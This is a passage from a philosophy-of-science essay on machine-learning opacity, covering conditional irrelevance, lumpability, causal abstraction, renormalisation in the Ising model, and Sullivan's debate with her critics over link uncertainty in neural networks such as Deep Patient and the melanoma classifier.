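In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) ask why training is hard to understand even for engineers who can record every weight at every step. They define learning opacity as a lack of understanding of what happens to the weights during training. Engineers can still be surprised by grokking, for instance, in which a network first memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones, then starts to do well on new ones after much more training.

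Stein and Raidl trace learning opacity to features that training shares with complex systems in nature. The results are sensitive to the starting weights and the training data, and there is feedback, because each change to the weights affects the next. A model with only two weights can show some of this. Suppose the output is the input times w₁ times w₂, and training has to bring the output to 1 when the input is 1. Small corrections raise both weights towards 1 if they start at 0.1, but lower both towards −1 if they start at −0.1. The finished models make identical predictions with different weights. The correction to each weight also depends on the value of the other, so nobody can work out the history of one without following both.

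Because these features belong to the way networks learn, Stein and Raidl conclude that some of the opacity may be irreducible. That seems right for the exact values of the weights, but not necessarily for broader facts. One of their examples of sensitivity is a ball on the ridge of a roof. We can predict that it will end up lower than it started, even though we can't predict which side it will roll down.

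### One problem or many

These many divisions raise the question of whether "opacity" names a single thing. In *In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?*, Beisbart (2026) starts from the difficulties that scientists report with machine learning, such as trouble predicting what a model will do, and asks whether opacity in Humphreys's sense explains them. He finds that some forms of machine learning are opaque in this sense, and that this explains part of the trouble but not all of it. Another cause is that researchers lack informative descriptions of trained models at a higher level than the weights. Beisbart leaves open whether to use "opacity" as an umbrella term for all the difficulties or as the name of one specific problem that does much to explain them.

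The umbrella use of "opacity" matches how scientists talk, but it lets an argument switch from one kind of opacity to another. Someone may show that publishing a network's weights ends the secrecy around it and then claim to have made it transparent, though its scale still makes it just as hard to understand. Humphreys's narrower sense is more useful for the comparison with idealisation because it requires a critic to say what is unknown, to whom, and why it matters for the result.

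### Black-boxing by choice

People sometimes treat a model as a black box even though they could look inside. The philosopher Helen Meskhidze, whose work on cosmology Doboszewski and Elder discuss, distinguishes black boxes as objects from black-boxing as a method. People who use the method deliberately ignore details of a model because they think those details don't matter for their purpose. For example, a programmer who calls a standard routine to sort a list could read the routine, but she only needs the sorted list.

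Black-boxing resembles abstraction, except that the details a person leaves out belong to the model rather than the target. Black-boxing is harmless if she is right that those details don't matter. Ideally she has a reason for thinking so, such as having tested a sorting routine on lists whose correct order she already knew.

According to Creel, Humphreys similarly advised scientists in 2004 to stop insisting on transparency where opacity cannot be removed, and to improve their models by trial and error, treating the connection between model and solution as a black box. Creel thinks this gives up too soon, because partial transparency is often available and helps people find artifacts. The programmer's case also differs from the one Humphreys had in mind, because she can inspect the routine if her sorted list looks wrong, while a scientist facing essential opacity does not have that option.

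### Four differences from idealisation

Idealisation is deliberate by definition, while opacity is usually a by-product. Engineers train a neural network to get accurate predictions and end up with millions of weights that nobody understands. Secrecy is an exception, because the owner deliberately makes the model opaque to other people, although those people did not choose it.

A modeller can also state an idealisation in a sentence, such as "molecules take up no room", and a reader can then object to it. Someone who finds a network opaque can say that she doesn't know how it reaches its outputs, but she can't say what she is missing. Modellers don't always state their idealisations, though, and a model may be opaque to a reader who doesn't know about one of them.

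People can try to estimate the effect of a stated assumption, for instance by comparing the ideal gas law with van der Waals' equation. They cannot make such a comparison for an element they have not identified. Testing the whole model on new cases is useful, but it measures only the combined effect of everything in the model, and only for cases like those tested. The difference is one of degree, because the errors from several idealisations can partly cancel, as in the carbon dioxide example, which makes them hard to estimate individually.

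Undoing an idealisation means changing the model, for instance by adding a term for friction. Some idealisations are hard to undo, as Rice argues about the Hardy–Weinberg model. A person can remove opacity by learning how the model works, without changing the model. So a model can be highly idealised without being at all opaque, like Schelling's checkerboard. Conversely, a network that predicts tomorrow's temperature from today's measurements may contain no false assumption that anyone could name, yet its users may have no idea how it works.

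Sullivan observes that scientists who choose such networks over minimal models seem to be choosing less understanding, then questions whether they are. The answer depends partly on which unknown parts are relevant. The table separates what the user knows (rows) from what affects the result (columns).

| | Relevant to the result | Irrelevant to the result |
|---|---|---|
| Known to the user | The 30% threshold in Schelling's model | The metal of the coins that serve as counters |
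| Unknown to the user | The skin tones in a melanoma network's training photographs, for a doctor who never learned of them | How the processor multiplies two numbers, if it does so correctly |

Only the lower left cell is opacity in Humphreys's sense. Idealisations belong in the upper row as long as the user knows about them. Those that Strevens defends, such as ignoring collisions in Boyle's law, are in the upper right. Ignoring the size of the molecules moves to the upper left when the gas is compressed into half a litre. The lower row is harder to use, because a person who doesn't know about an element usually can't tell which column it belongs in. The doctor, for example, might have guessed that the training photographs were as irrelevant to her as the processor.

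### A network with readable weights

Suppose a company publishes every weight of a network. A very small network shows what a reader gains from this. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of which is 0 or 1, and two nodes between them and the output y:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

All the numbers are visible, but most readers will not see at a glance what the network does. Trying all four combinations of inputs shows that the output is 1 if exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. This supports Søgaard's conjecture that no small model is inference-opaque. A network with thirty such inputs would have more than a billion combinations to try, and a photograph has far more than thirty pixels.

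Being able to work through every computation would not completely remove opacity. Beisbart imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows every relevant detail of a simulation's computations and has checked them all. She may know that a variable exceeded 0.8 at one step and 1 at the next, yet not grasp that it exceeded 1 because of its earlier value. Her knowledge also doesn't guarantee that she could say what would have happened if one computation had gone differently.

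Publishing the weights therefore ends secrecy and moves each individual weight to the upper row of the table, but what the weights do together can remain in the lower left. On a strict reading of Humphreys, a reader who knew every weight and every step would face no opacity if those were the only relevant elements. It seems better to count facts about what the weights jointly respond to as relevant elements too, at least for someone who has to judge whether the network will work on new cases.

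### A simulation with forgotten approximations

Suppose engineers wrote a program decades ago that others still use. The engineers knowingly made approximations and have since retired without leaving notes. One routine calculates the speed of a falling body as v = gt, which leaves out friction. In Norton's example of a body falling through a thin medium, the error after one second is about half a per cent, which was small enough for the engineers' purposes. A later user runs the program for a minute of fall. It gives 588 metres per second, while the equation with friction gives 442, so the result is a third too high.

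The missing friction has been an idealisation since the authors wrote the routine. For the later user it is also a source of opacity, because she doesn't know about it and it affects her result. Humphreys's definition allows for this because it makes opacity relative to a person and a time. On the four points, the omission was deliberate but is no longer stated anywhere, and nobody can estimate its effect or undo it until someone finds it again. The routine is short, so finding it would probably take no more than an hour with the code.

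Modellers build large climate models over many years from separate models of the air, the oceans, the ice and so on. They make the parts fit with kludges, which are local fixes that have no basis in theory and are there because the program failed without them. Creel describes how kludges can change a model's actual algorithm while its official description leaves them out. Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg, whose work she discusses, think that no method could now restore the kind of transparency they have in mind to some climate models. A forgotten kludge may be harmless, or the whole result may depend on it, and reading the code line by line will not always show which.

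## When internal detail makes no difference

A forgotten makeshift fix in a climate model is harmless if changing it would leave the forecast the same. Many arguments for leaving part of a model unexplained rely on a similar claim, that changing the part would not affect the result. Such a claim can be true for one question and false for another, and people can easily believe it without good evidence.

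### Conditional irrelevance

In *Explanatory autonomy*, Woodward (2018) explains the idea with a pigeon that pecks at red targets of any shade but not at targets of other colours. Changing the target from scarlet to green stops the pecking, so the exact shade can make a difference. But if we already know that the target is red, learning that it is scarlet doesn't help predict whether the pigeon will peck, so the shade is irrelevant conditional on the target's being red.

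Call the outcome E, the broad variables X and the detailed variables Y. On Woodward's definition, Y is irrelevant to E conditional on X if:

1. some change in X would change E;
2. some change in Y would change E;
3. as long as X keeps the same value, whatever that value is, no change in Y would change E.

If the detail settles the broad variable, as the shade settles whether a target is red, the last condition means that E depends on Y only through X. For some rule g:

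E = g(X(Y))

A program can compute the factorial of 7 (7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, or 5,040) by calling itself on smaller and smaller numbers or by keeping a running product. Sullivan points out that a climate scientist whose model uses factorials doesn't need to know which method the program follows. But the method matters to a programmer who wants to check the calculation halfway through, because only the second method keeps track of the product so far. Whether a detail matters therefore depends on the outcome in question.

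Woodward warns against confusing conditional irrelevance with multiple realisability, the weaker idea that different detailed states can give rise to the same broad state. If two shades of red make the pigeon peck, the shade can vary to some extent, but conditional irrelevance requires that every shade of red would make it peck.

Few real systems meet such a strict condition. The pressure of a gas depends almost entirely on broad variables such as its temperature and volume, but the positions of its molecules can matter in rare arrangements, such as when all of them are in the left half of the container. With 100 molecules moving independently, the chance of this is about 1 in 10³⁰, and with a mole of gas it is far smaller. Woodward therefore also allows "almost irrelevance", where the exceptions are rare, or where the detail makes no difference within some large range that includes the most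 likely values.

He concludes that if the detail is conditionally irrelevant, an explanation in terms of the broad variables is no worse than a detailed one, even if someone could produce the detailed one. He doesn't claim that it is better. But he denies that people use broad variables only for convenience, because whether such variables are enough depends on the system. In some systems, no manageable set of them accounts for the effect of the detail.

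Knowing the detail isn't enough to identify the broad variables either. Richard Feynman helped to create quantum electrodynamics, the fundamental theory of how electrons behave. Yet Woodward reports that in the mid-1950s Feynman said he did not understand why superconductivity occurs. John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer later won a Nobel Prize for showing what it depends on.

### A machine with a hidden temperature

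Many models give only probabilities, and a small example shows when internal detail makes no difference to those probabilities. Suppose a machine is always either running cool (a1), running hot (a2) or stopped (b). Every hour it either changes state or stays as it is, with probabilities that depend only on its present state. This process is a Markov chain. An observer who cannot measure the temperature sees only whether the machine is running, and so treats a1 and a2 as a single block, A.

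Suppose first that the machine stops with probability 0.2 in any hour, whether it is hot or cool. If s is the probability that a running machine is hot, the probability of its stopping is

0.2(1 − s) + 0.2s = 0.2

The result does not depend on the hidden split, s. The observer can also calculate that the machine has a 0.8³, or 51%, chance of running for three hours without a stop, and a thermometer would not improve this forecast.

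Now suppose that the hot machine stops with probability 0.4. The probability of stopping becomes

0.2(1 − s) + 0.4s = 0.2 + 0.2s

This can be anything from 0.2, if the machine is certainly cool, to 0.4, if it is certainly hot, so an observer who knows only that the machine is running cannot give a single figure.

The probability of stopping can also change over time. Suppose a machine is equally likely to start hot or cool, and stays that way until it stops. In the first hour, the probability of stopping is 0.30. Hot machines stop sooner, so a machine that is still running is more likely to be a cool one. The probability falls to about 0.286 in the second hour and 0.272 in the third. The observer now needs to know how long the machine has been running, even though running time does not itself affect the chance of stopping.

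The general condition for ignoring such splits is called lumpability. Group the states of a Markov chain into blocks, and write p(i, k) for the probability of moving from state i to state k. The chain is lumpable if, for any blocks B and C and any two states i and j in B,

Σ p(i, k) = Σ p(j, k), with both sums taken over all the states k in C

All the states in a block must have the same total probability of moving into any given block. If they do, the blocks form a Markov chain of their own, however the starting probability is split among the states within each block. The machine can switch between hot and cool at any rate, and can be either hot or cool after a restart. The condition can also hold approximately. If the two probabilities of stopping are 0.20 and 0.21, ignoring the temperature causes an error of at most one percentage point in the forecast for the next hour.

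A detail that matters can also be undetectable from the observer's records. Suppose a machine stops in a given hour with probability 0.4 if it is hot and 0.2 if it is cool, and a running machine is equally likely to be hot or cool at the start of each hour, whatever happened before. The probability of stopping is then 0.3 every hour, so a record of when the machine ran and stopped would look as if temperature had no effect. But an engineer who kept the machine cool would cut the probability to 0.2.

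Woodward defines irrelevance by what would happen if someone intervened, not by statistics. This matters because anyone who only wants to forecast how an undisturbed machine will behave can safely ignore the temperature, but the temperature is the most useful fact about the machine for preventing breakdowns.

### Causal abstraction

Researchers who study causal models have turned this concern with interventions into a test for whether a broad model fits a detailed one. It needs a map τ, which turns each detailed state into a broad one, and a rule ω, which pairs each intervention on the detailed model with an intervention on the broad model. The broad model is a causal abstraction of the detailed one if, for every intervention i that the researchers allow,

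τ(result of i in the detailed model) = result of ω(i) in the broad model

Intervening and then coarse-graining must agree with coarse-graining and then intervening. If the models are probabilistic, the two sides must give the same probabilities.

In the machine example, "start it hot" and "start it cool" both translate into "start it". If both temperatures give a 0.2 chance of stopping in the next hour, the two-state model also gives 0.2 and passes. If they give 0.4 and 0.2, it fails because its single figure cannot match both. It fails even for the machine whose records showed a steady 0.3.

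The usual medical example is total cholesterol, which is largely the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL. In the simplified textbook picture, LDL raises the risk of heart disease and HDL lowers it. A treatment that raises the total by 20 units could therefore do harm or good, depending on which kind it raises. Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines, whom Woodward cites, call such an intervention ambiguous. A model that contains only total cholesterol cannot be a causal abstraction of one that contains both kinds if the allowed interventions include changing each kind separately.

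That proviso matters because a model can pass with a short list of interventions and fail with a longer one. If the only possible intervention is switching the machine on, and it is equally likely to start hot or cool, the two-state model with its figure of 0.3 passes. It fails once someone installs a cooling system. Researchers apply the same test to neural networks, where the choice of interventions matters just as much.

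### Why different magnets behave alike

Someone with the machine's table of probabilities can check for lumpability by adding a few numbers. Nobody can do this for the particles in a magnet, but physicists have another way to show that most of the detail is irrelevant to certain questions. *Certifying Learned Variables* (Freeborn, 2026) explains it using the Ising model.

The Ising model represents a magnet as a grid of "spins", each of which is +1 or −1. Neighbouring spins have less energy when they match. The total energy is

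H = −J Σ sᵢsⱼ

where the sum runs over neighbouring pairs and J is a positive constant. At temperature T, in suitable units, the probability of an arrangement is proportional to e^(−H/T). Two neighbours on their own are e^(2J/T) times as likely to match as to differ. This is about 7.4 times when T equals J, but only 1.2 times when T is 10J. Heat therefore weakens the tendency to line up. On a large square grid, the overall alignment disappears at a critical temperature, T_c, of about 2.27J.

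Near that temperature, spins influence each other over long distances. The typical distance, called the correlation length ξ, follows the rule

ξ ∼ |T − T_c|^(−ν)

The exponent ν is exactly 1 for flat grids, so halving the gap between T and T_c doubles the correlation length. The same exponent appears in grids of other shapes, and in models of gases and metal alloys that don't involve magnetism. These systems belong to one universality class, and Rice's defence of idealised models relies on such classes.

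Physicists explain the shared exponent with a method called renormalisation:

1. Divide the grid into small blocks, say three spins by three.
2. Replace each block with one spin, which takes the value that most of the spins in the block have.
3. Shrink the new grid so that its spins are as close together as the old ones were.
4. Work out which interactions between the new spins would produce the patterns on the new grid.
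5. Repeat.

Each round removes fine detail and produces a new set of interactions. At a fixed point, another round leaves the interactions unchanged. If a system starts slightly away from the fixed point, each round that shrinks lengths by a factor b multiplies the departure by b^y, where y depends on the kind of departure. Physicists call departures that grow (positive y) relevant and those that shrink (negative y) irrelevant.

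With blocks three spins wide, b is 3. A small change in temperature has a y of 1 in this model, so a departure of 0.01 grows to 0.27 after three rounds. A departure of the same size with a y of −2 would shrink to about 0.000014. Changes in the shape of the grid also shrink, so grids of different shapes end up at the same fixed point and have the same exponent.

The shape of the grid does not affect the exponent, but it does change the critical temperature, which is about 2.27J on a square grid and 3.64J on a triangular one. A physicist can therefore ignore the shape when working out how the correlation length grows, but needs to know it to predict the temperature at which the magnet loses its alignment.

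### Whether showing irrelevance is part of explaining

On Strevens's account, we reach an explanation by removing irrelevant detail, and the explanation consists of the difference-makers that remain. Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, think that in some cases we explain something by showing why the detail is irrelevant. They contend that a very simple model can explain how real systems behave even if the features it shares with them are not what makes it explanatory. For example, the Ising model helps to explain real magnets and fluids because renormalisation shows why all these systems must behave alike on a large scale.

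Marc Lange objects that this account is really the same as the one it was meant to replace. The model and the real systems share features, such as their number of dimensions and a symmetry between two opposite states, and perhaps the explanation lies in these. Defenders of Batterman and Rice answer that Lange is considering how a model explains one particular system, when the question is why such different systems behave alike. Batterman replies to Lange and several other critics in *Universality and RG Explanations* (2017).

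Each side seems right about a different question. To explain why one magnet has an exponent of 1, it may be enough to cite its dimensions, its symmetry and the short range of its forces. But a list of the features that a magnet and an alloy share does not explain why their many differences don't affect the exponent, whereas renormalisation does.

Batterman and Rice argue that an explanation must include why the details it leaves out are irrelevant. Someone who happens to ignore the right details can predict as well as a physicist who knows why they are irrelevant, but on their view that person lacks part of the explanation.

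### Freeborn's certificates

Physicists chose the broad variable in the Ising model themselves, but neural networks can now find broad variables in raw data. Freeborn asks when physicists have good reason to treat a variable found this way as part of a system's physics. He thinks good predictions are not enough, because the variable may be a proxy that was only correlated with the real cause in the data.

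His test concerns variations, meaning changes to a system, to its surroundings or from one system to another. He distinguishes three sets of them:

T_obs ⊆ T_irr ⊆ T

T contains all the variations under consideration. T_irr contains those that, according to physical theory, should leave the variable's relationship to the outcome intact. T_obs is the part of T_irr covered by existing data. A variable is "effective" if the relationship holds across all of T_irr, and a proxy if it fails anywhere in it. Physicists have certified a variable when they have good reason to believe that the relationship holds across T_irr and have settled what belongs in T_irr without looking at where the variable succeeds. Otherwise they could excuse any failure by saying that the case fell outside T_irr.

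Freeborn's example of a variable that passes comes from the Ising model. Maciej Koch-Janusz and Zohar Ringel gave a neural network sample arrangements of spins but not the energy formula. The network had to compress each small block of spins into one variable, h, that carried as much information as possible about the distant surroundings, E. The measure was mutual information:

I(h; E) = Σ p(h, e) log [p(h, e) / (p(h)p(e))]

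The mutual information between h, the network's summary of a block, and E, the block's surroundings, is zero if h gives no information about E, and it rises as h gives more. A buffer zone separated the block from its surroundings so that short-range patterns could not help predict E. The network arrived at the majority rule that physicists already used. Applying the network's rule repeatedly gave an exponent of 1.0 ± 0.15, and the exact value is 1.

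Freeborn thinks this variable deserves a certificate for three reasons taken together. First, physicists can use renormalisation theory to determine in advance which variations are irrelevant. Second, Amit Gordon and colleagues have shown that, in suitable systems, this kind of compression keeps the quantities whose correlations fade most slowly with distance, and these control large-scale behaviour. Third, the results agree with values already known from theory. This is also true in a second system, made of tiles that each cover two neighbouring grid points, where the method gave 1.00037 for a quantity whose theoretical value is 1. None of these reasons requires anyone to recognise the majority rule.

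Freeborn's other case is "softness", a quantity that predicts which particles in a glass-forming liquid are about to move. Glass forms when a liquid cools too quickly to crystallise, and most of its particles hardly move while small groups suddenly rearrange. Ekin Cubuk and colleagues described the surroundings of each particle by a list of numbers, F, and trained a classifier to separate particles about to rearrange from stable ones. Softness is the classifier's score:

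S = w·F − b

where w is a list of learned weights and b a learned constant. In one set of simulations, about 90% of the particles on the verge of rearranging had a positive score. Softness also fits a formula in which each particle has to cross an energy barrier before it can move:

P(rearrange | S) ∝ exp[Σ(S) − ΔE(S)/T]

Here ΔE is the barrier height and Σ is a contribution from entropy (not a sum). The barrier inferred from the simulations varies roughly linearly with S.

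Physicists can calculate softness but don't know which physical property it measures, or whether it measures a single one. Freeborn calls it opaque for that reason, but he doesn't think this alone prevents certification. The obstacle is that physicists have no agreed theory (T_irr) of which materials, densities and preparation methods the formula should hold for. Some theories of glass don't give local structure a governing role. Without T_irr, further testing can't show that the formula holds across the full range it should cover.

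Arabind Swain and colleagues also built a model in which they knew the true barrier. With realistic amounts of data, the procedure behind softness gave a barrier that was systematically too low, even though its predictions stayed accurate. Freeborn concludes that physicists should suspend judgement about whether softness is a proxy. They could make progress with a theory that made predictions in advance, for instance that changing the density alters how many particles have each softness value but leaves the form of the barrier formula unchanged.

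Freeborn is right to demand an independent range, but his successful case does not fully test his claim that physicists can certify a variable they have not identified. They had already recognised the majority rule and knew the exponent. He reasonably presents the case as a calibration, in which a method that does not use the variable's identity reaches an answer that other evidence confirms. But physicists could certify the variable because the theory of these magnets is so complete, and a network can add least where the theory is complete. Freeborn expects that in fields without such a theory, learned variables will often predict well but remain uncertified.

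### What a black box can hide

All these tests require someone to show that a detail is irrelevant, but opacity can hide the evidence needed to show it. An observer who cannot measure the machine's temperature may notice that its chance of stopping drifts, but if the machine is equally likely to be hot or cool every hour, she sees nothing unusual. She would have to control the temperature to discover its effect, and she may not know that it varies.

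Biologists face a similar difficulty with convergent evolution, the independent origin of similar biological forms and functions (Powell and Mariscal 2015, *Convergent evolution as natural experiment*). Sharks and dolphins have similar streamlined bodies, although dolphins descend from land mammals. A simple explanation is that both hunt by swimming fast, and a streamlined body makes this easier. This explanation treats genes and bodily development as a black box. Since two such different lineages arrived at similar shapes, the genetic and developmental details may seem irrelevant.

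In *The Whole Story* (2017), Strevens asks whether such an explanation is complete or only a sketch of a fuller one, and tentatively concludes that it is incomplete. According to Sullivan, Strevens argues that we don't know whether particular features of each species' history made a difference to what evolved, but suspects that they did.

Sullivan replies that Strevens has misidentified the problem, which she attributes to link uncertainty, a lack of evidence that the general explanation applies to the particular populations. If biologists removed that uncertainty, the explanation could leave the mechanisms as black boxes.

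She is right that evidence can sometimes show that internal detail makes no difference without anyone examining that detail. Engineers can measure the drag on a shark-shaped object in a water tank, and the result doesn't depend on which genes build a shark. But convergence alone is weak evidence that history is irrelevant. It shows that some different histories led to the same shape, which is multiple realisability. Conditional irrelevance would require all histories with the same need for speed to lead to that shape. Even if biologists picked ten lineages at random and found the same shape in every one, up to about a quarter of such lineages could still turn out differently at the usual 95% confidence level. In practice the sample is not random, because biologists pay special attention to the lineages that converged.

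The drag experiment also covers only part of the explanation. It shows that a streamlined body would help a fast swimmer, but not that a given lineage could have evolved one. That depends on which body shapes the lineage's genes and development could produce, and the explanation puts genes and development in the black box. Removing Sullivan's link uncertainty for this part would largely require evidence about the mechanisms that Strevens wanted to include.

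## Evidence that ties an opaque model to its target

Link uncertainty, the lack of evidence that a model applies to its target, has its main role in an argument about neural networks. In 2022 Sullivan argued that scientists can use a network to understand the world without fully understanding the network, as long as they have evidence connecting the two. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

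1. People can understand a model's target without knowing how the model carries out its procedure.
2. Ignorance of a model rules out understanding only if people know nothing about it except its inputs and outputs.
3. The builders of neural networks know more than that about them.
4. So when a network fails to help anyone understand its target, the main reason is a lack of evidence for the link.

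Her critics mostly agree that such evidence is necessary. They doubt that researchers can get enough of it while the network stays opaque.

### From factorials to neural networks

Sullivan supports the first premise with the example of a program that computes factorials. Someone who needs only the answer can ignore which of two methods the program uses. She calls such a hidden method an implementation black box. These boxes occur at several levels, because each step of a procedure has steps of its own. A programmer may know that the program keeps a running product but not how it multiplies two numbers. Engineers divide programs this way so that they can work on one part without studying the rest.

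People who run Schelling's checkerboard model of segregation on a computer don't usually follow which counter moves when, and the program could even pick the next counter at random. They still learn the same thing about segregation, because the explanation is about the overall pattern rather than the path of any one counter. Sullivan grants that these details would matter if they changed the overall result.

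If people knew only that the model turns mixed boards into segregated ones, they would have no reason to connect it with anyone's preferences about neighbours, so it could not explain segregation. The model would then be a black box at the highest level. How much harm this opacity does depends partly on what the user already knows. Someone who knows what factorials are can use a factorial calculator without seeing how it works, but to anyone else its outputs are just numbers.

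Sullivan thinks neural networks are more open than that. The builder chooses the design and the training method, and knows from tests how well the network does on new examples. The builder can also use a saliency map, a picture that highlights the parts of an image that most influence the output. If a network meant to tell wolves from dogs relies on the snow behind the wolves, the map may reveal it.

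Schelling's model of segregation shows that a transparent model can fail to explain its target for lack of evidence. When he published it in 1971, anyone could see how it worked, but nobody had evidence that mild preferences about neighbours affected where people moved in real cities. According to Sullivan, W. A. V. Clark ran the first tests in 1991 and 1992, and they gave limited evidence that such preferences are an actual cause of segregation. The model hadn't changed in those twenty years, but it could now help to explain real cities. This case leaves open whether an opaque model can explain its target once it has such evidence.

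### Three networks with different evidence

Sullivan tries to answer it by comparing three networks from 2016 to 2018, which she treats as equally opaque. They are old by machine learning standards, but her argument depends on how much evidence ties each one to its target, not on how they compare with later systems.

The earliest is Deep Patient, which Miotto and colleagues built at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They trained it on the medical records of more than 700,000 patients and studied its predictions for 76,214 of them, each with at least ten records between 1980 and 2013 and at least one new diagnosis in 2014. The network had to predict which of 78 diseases a patient would develop, including schizophrenia, which doctors find hard to predict. Sullivan reports that it raised accuracy by 15%.

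The researchers used medical knowledge to design Deep Patient. For example, they left out HIV because infection depends so much on behaviour. But the network had trouble predicting diabetes without complications, which should have been easy. The researchers suspected that this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so how often a patient had been tested was little help in predicting who would get it. If they were right, the network was relying partly on doctors' decisions to order tests. A doctor's suspicion can predict an illness very well without causing it. Sullivan concludes that researchers can use Deep Patient to find hypotheses about disease, but would have to check them with clinical trials, long-term studies or further statistical models.

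The melanoma classifier, built by Esteva and colleagues in 2017, learned from labelled photographs of moles and skin cancers. Sullivan says its makers claimed that it outperformed dermatologists, though the title of their paper calls it only "dermatologist-level". The evidence for the link was extensive before anyone built the network. Doctors already decide which moles to biopsy largely by how they look, and they have good reasons to. Sullivan therefore thinks the network can help doctors understand why a particular mole calls for a biopsy, at least for the mostly white patients whose skin it learned from.

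The third network, built by Wang and Kosinski in 2018, predicted people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. The photographs came from dating websites where people had stated their orientation, and showed only white Americans. Given five pictures each of a gay person and a straight person, the network correctly identified which was which 91% of the time for men and 83% for women.

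These figures are for pairs, and sorting a whole population is much harder. Suppose that 5% of men are gay and that the network's scores for gay and straight men follow bell curves of equal width. A cut-off that classified about 83% of each group correctly would label about 205 of every 1,000 men as gay, but only about 41 of those 205 would be gay.

Wang and Kosinski also took their result as support for the theory that sexual orientation depends on exposure to certain hormones before birth. The theory predicts that gay men and lesbians will have facial features less typical of their sex. Sullivan objects that the network used grooming and the conventions of dating photographs, which have nothing to do with hormones in the womb. The network also treated orientation as fixed and binary, and people who are open about their orientation on a dating site may not be typical. She adds that other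 research counts against the theory, or against facial features as a guide to orientation. Good predictions on dating photographs could not make up for these problems.

She therefore holds that the melanoma network gives the most understanding of its target and the face network the least. She argues that opacity cannot explain the difference, because all three models are equally opaque.

### Räz and Beisbart's objections

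The philosophers Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart point out that this inference is weaker than it looks. The comparison supports the claim that evidence for the link matters, but it doesn't show that understanding the network is unnecessary. If a gardener gives three plants the same dim light and different amounts of water, and the best-watered plant grows tallest, she has learned that water matters, but not whether the plants would grow better in the sun. To test whether opacity matters, researchers would need to compare an opaque model with a non-opaque one that has equally good evidence for the link.

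Räz and Beisbart also reject the analogy with factorials. Anyone who knows the rule for factorials knows the right answer for every whole number, and can ignore how a program gets there. No one can write down such a rule for recognising handwriting. A standard set of handwritten digits has 70,000 labelled images, each 28 pixels by 28. Even if every pixel were either black or white, there would be 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, possible images, so people know the right answers for only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. The rule that the trained network follows is too complicated to state, so its user doesn't fully know what the network computes or how.

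This seems right, and it undermines the first premise as applied to networks. Sullivan's third premise is easier to defend, because she claims only that builders know something about how a network works. Räz and Beisbart doubt that they know enough. They cite an experiment in which Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues shuffled the labels on sets of training images, so that a picture of a dog might be labelled "truck". Networks still learned to give the shuffled labels for the training images, which they could do only by memorising them. But when the labels are correct, networks also do well on images outside the training set, which memorising wouldn't achieve. By 2022, researchers had made progress on explaining this difference but had not agreed on a general explanation.

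Räz and Beisbart argue that if nobody knows why a network succeeds, it may be succeeding for the wrong reasons, such as a correlation that holds only in the data. They hope for theorems that bound how badly a network can do on new cases. Such theorems would help, but probably less than Räz and Beisbart suggest, because the usual ones assume that the new cases come from the same source as the training data. Deep Patient could satisfy such a theorem and still rely on doctors' testing habits, as long as those habits stayed the same.

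Much also depends on what counts as understanding. Sullivan says that Deep Patient explains how it is possible to predict many diseases with one model. Räz and Beisbart reply that this is a fact about prediction and does not explain how a disease could develop. Schelling's model, by contrast, is a how-possibly explanation of segregation itself. Räz and Beisbart accept that networks can add to understanding in a loose sense by suggesting hypotheses and revealing correlations, but they deny that an opaque network can give the understanding that comes with a correct explanation of why something happens.

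### Evidence about an unknown feature

Clark knew the one cause in Schelling's model, so he could test the model by looking for evidence that real people have preferences about their neighbours and act on them. To test Deep Patient the same way, researchers have to know which patterns in the medical records it uses. Boge argues that people often can't identify the features a network has learned, or can't describe them with any concept they have. Researchers can hardly gather evidence that a feature matters in the world if they can't say what it is.

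The melanoma network has the same difficulty, though less obviously. Doctors have plenty of evidence that the look of a mole is connected with cancer. This ties the network's input to its target, but it doesn't show which aspects of the photograph the network relies on. The doctors' evidence applies if the network uses colour and an irregular border, as dermatologists do, but not if it uses something about the way clinics photograph suspicious moles. Sullivan thinks it's an advantage that the network might discover new visual patterns, but doctors don't yet have evidence connecting those patterns with cancer.

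For this reason Räz and Beisbart deny that link uncertainty and ignorance of the model are independent. Researchers who reduce one will usually reduce the other. Sullivan came close to agreeing in a reply to the philosophers Michael Tamir and Elay Shech, who had tried to make her distinctions more precise.

Tamir and Shech agree that some details of a model are irrelevant, and compare them to the colour of ink on a map. They think other details differ in kind, and are more like the way a map shows which places are connected. Sullivan, in *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, answers that no detail is relevant or irrelevant in itself. A model's programming language, for example, has nothing to do with how melanoma develops, but it may matter a great deal to an engineer who wants to know whether the program will crash in a hospital, because some languages guard against errors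 that others allow.

She then says that knowing which features a model relies on matters more when the target is something in the world, because researchers may need that knowledge to reduce link uncertainty. She also agrees with Tamir and Shech that if several methods of interpreting a network pick out the same features, people need to know less about how the network combines them.

This position is sensible but more demanding than the slogan that opacity doesn't matter. The weights may stay opaque, but in many cases researchers must find out what the weights jointly respond to. Sullivan describes this as a problem about the world outside the model, while Räz and Beisbart would call the same knowledge an understanding of the model. Their disagreement here is partly about words, but they also disagree about how much researchers already know.

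Tamir and Shech also distinguish two kinds of link uncertainty. A model may lack empirical support, or its data may fail to represent what the researchers wanted to study. Sullivan accepts this distinction and mentions a network that predicted deaths from pneumonia accurately but rated patients with asthma as low-risk. Their risk was low because hospitals already gave them special treatment, so the correlation was real but the wrong one to use in deciding whom to treat.

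Tamir and Shech suggest that people can use a network to understand how the features in its data are related, but that they shouldn't expect it to give them causes as well. Sullivan agrees that this is sometimes true but objects to it as a general rule, because scientists use relationships in data to learn about something else. She and the philosopher Insa Lawler developed an account in which a model can lead people to an explanation without being one itself. The network suggests a possible cause, and evidence from outside the network has to show whether that cause is real.

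### A missing link or a missing mechanism

In *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, Jensen (2026) argues that people lack knowledge of the causal mechanism behind the regularity a network describes, and that Sullivan has misdescribed this gap. Jensen calls it "mechanism uncertainty". In her view, networks are quite unlike toy models such as Schelling's. They are phenomenological models, which describe a regularity in observations without explaining what produces it. Such models already have empirical support, because they come from data about the target.

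A familiar example of a phenomenological model is Kepler's law of planetary motion. If T is the time a planet takes to go round the sun, in years, and a is its average distance from the sun, in multiples of the Earth's distance, then
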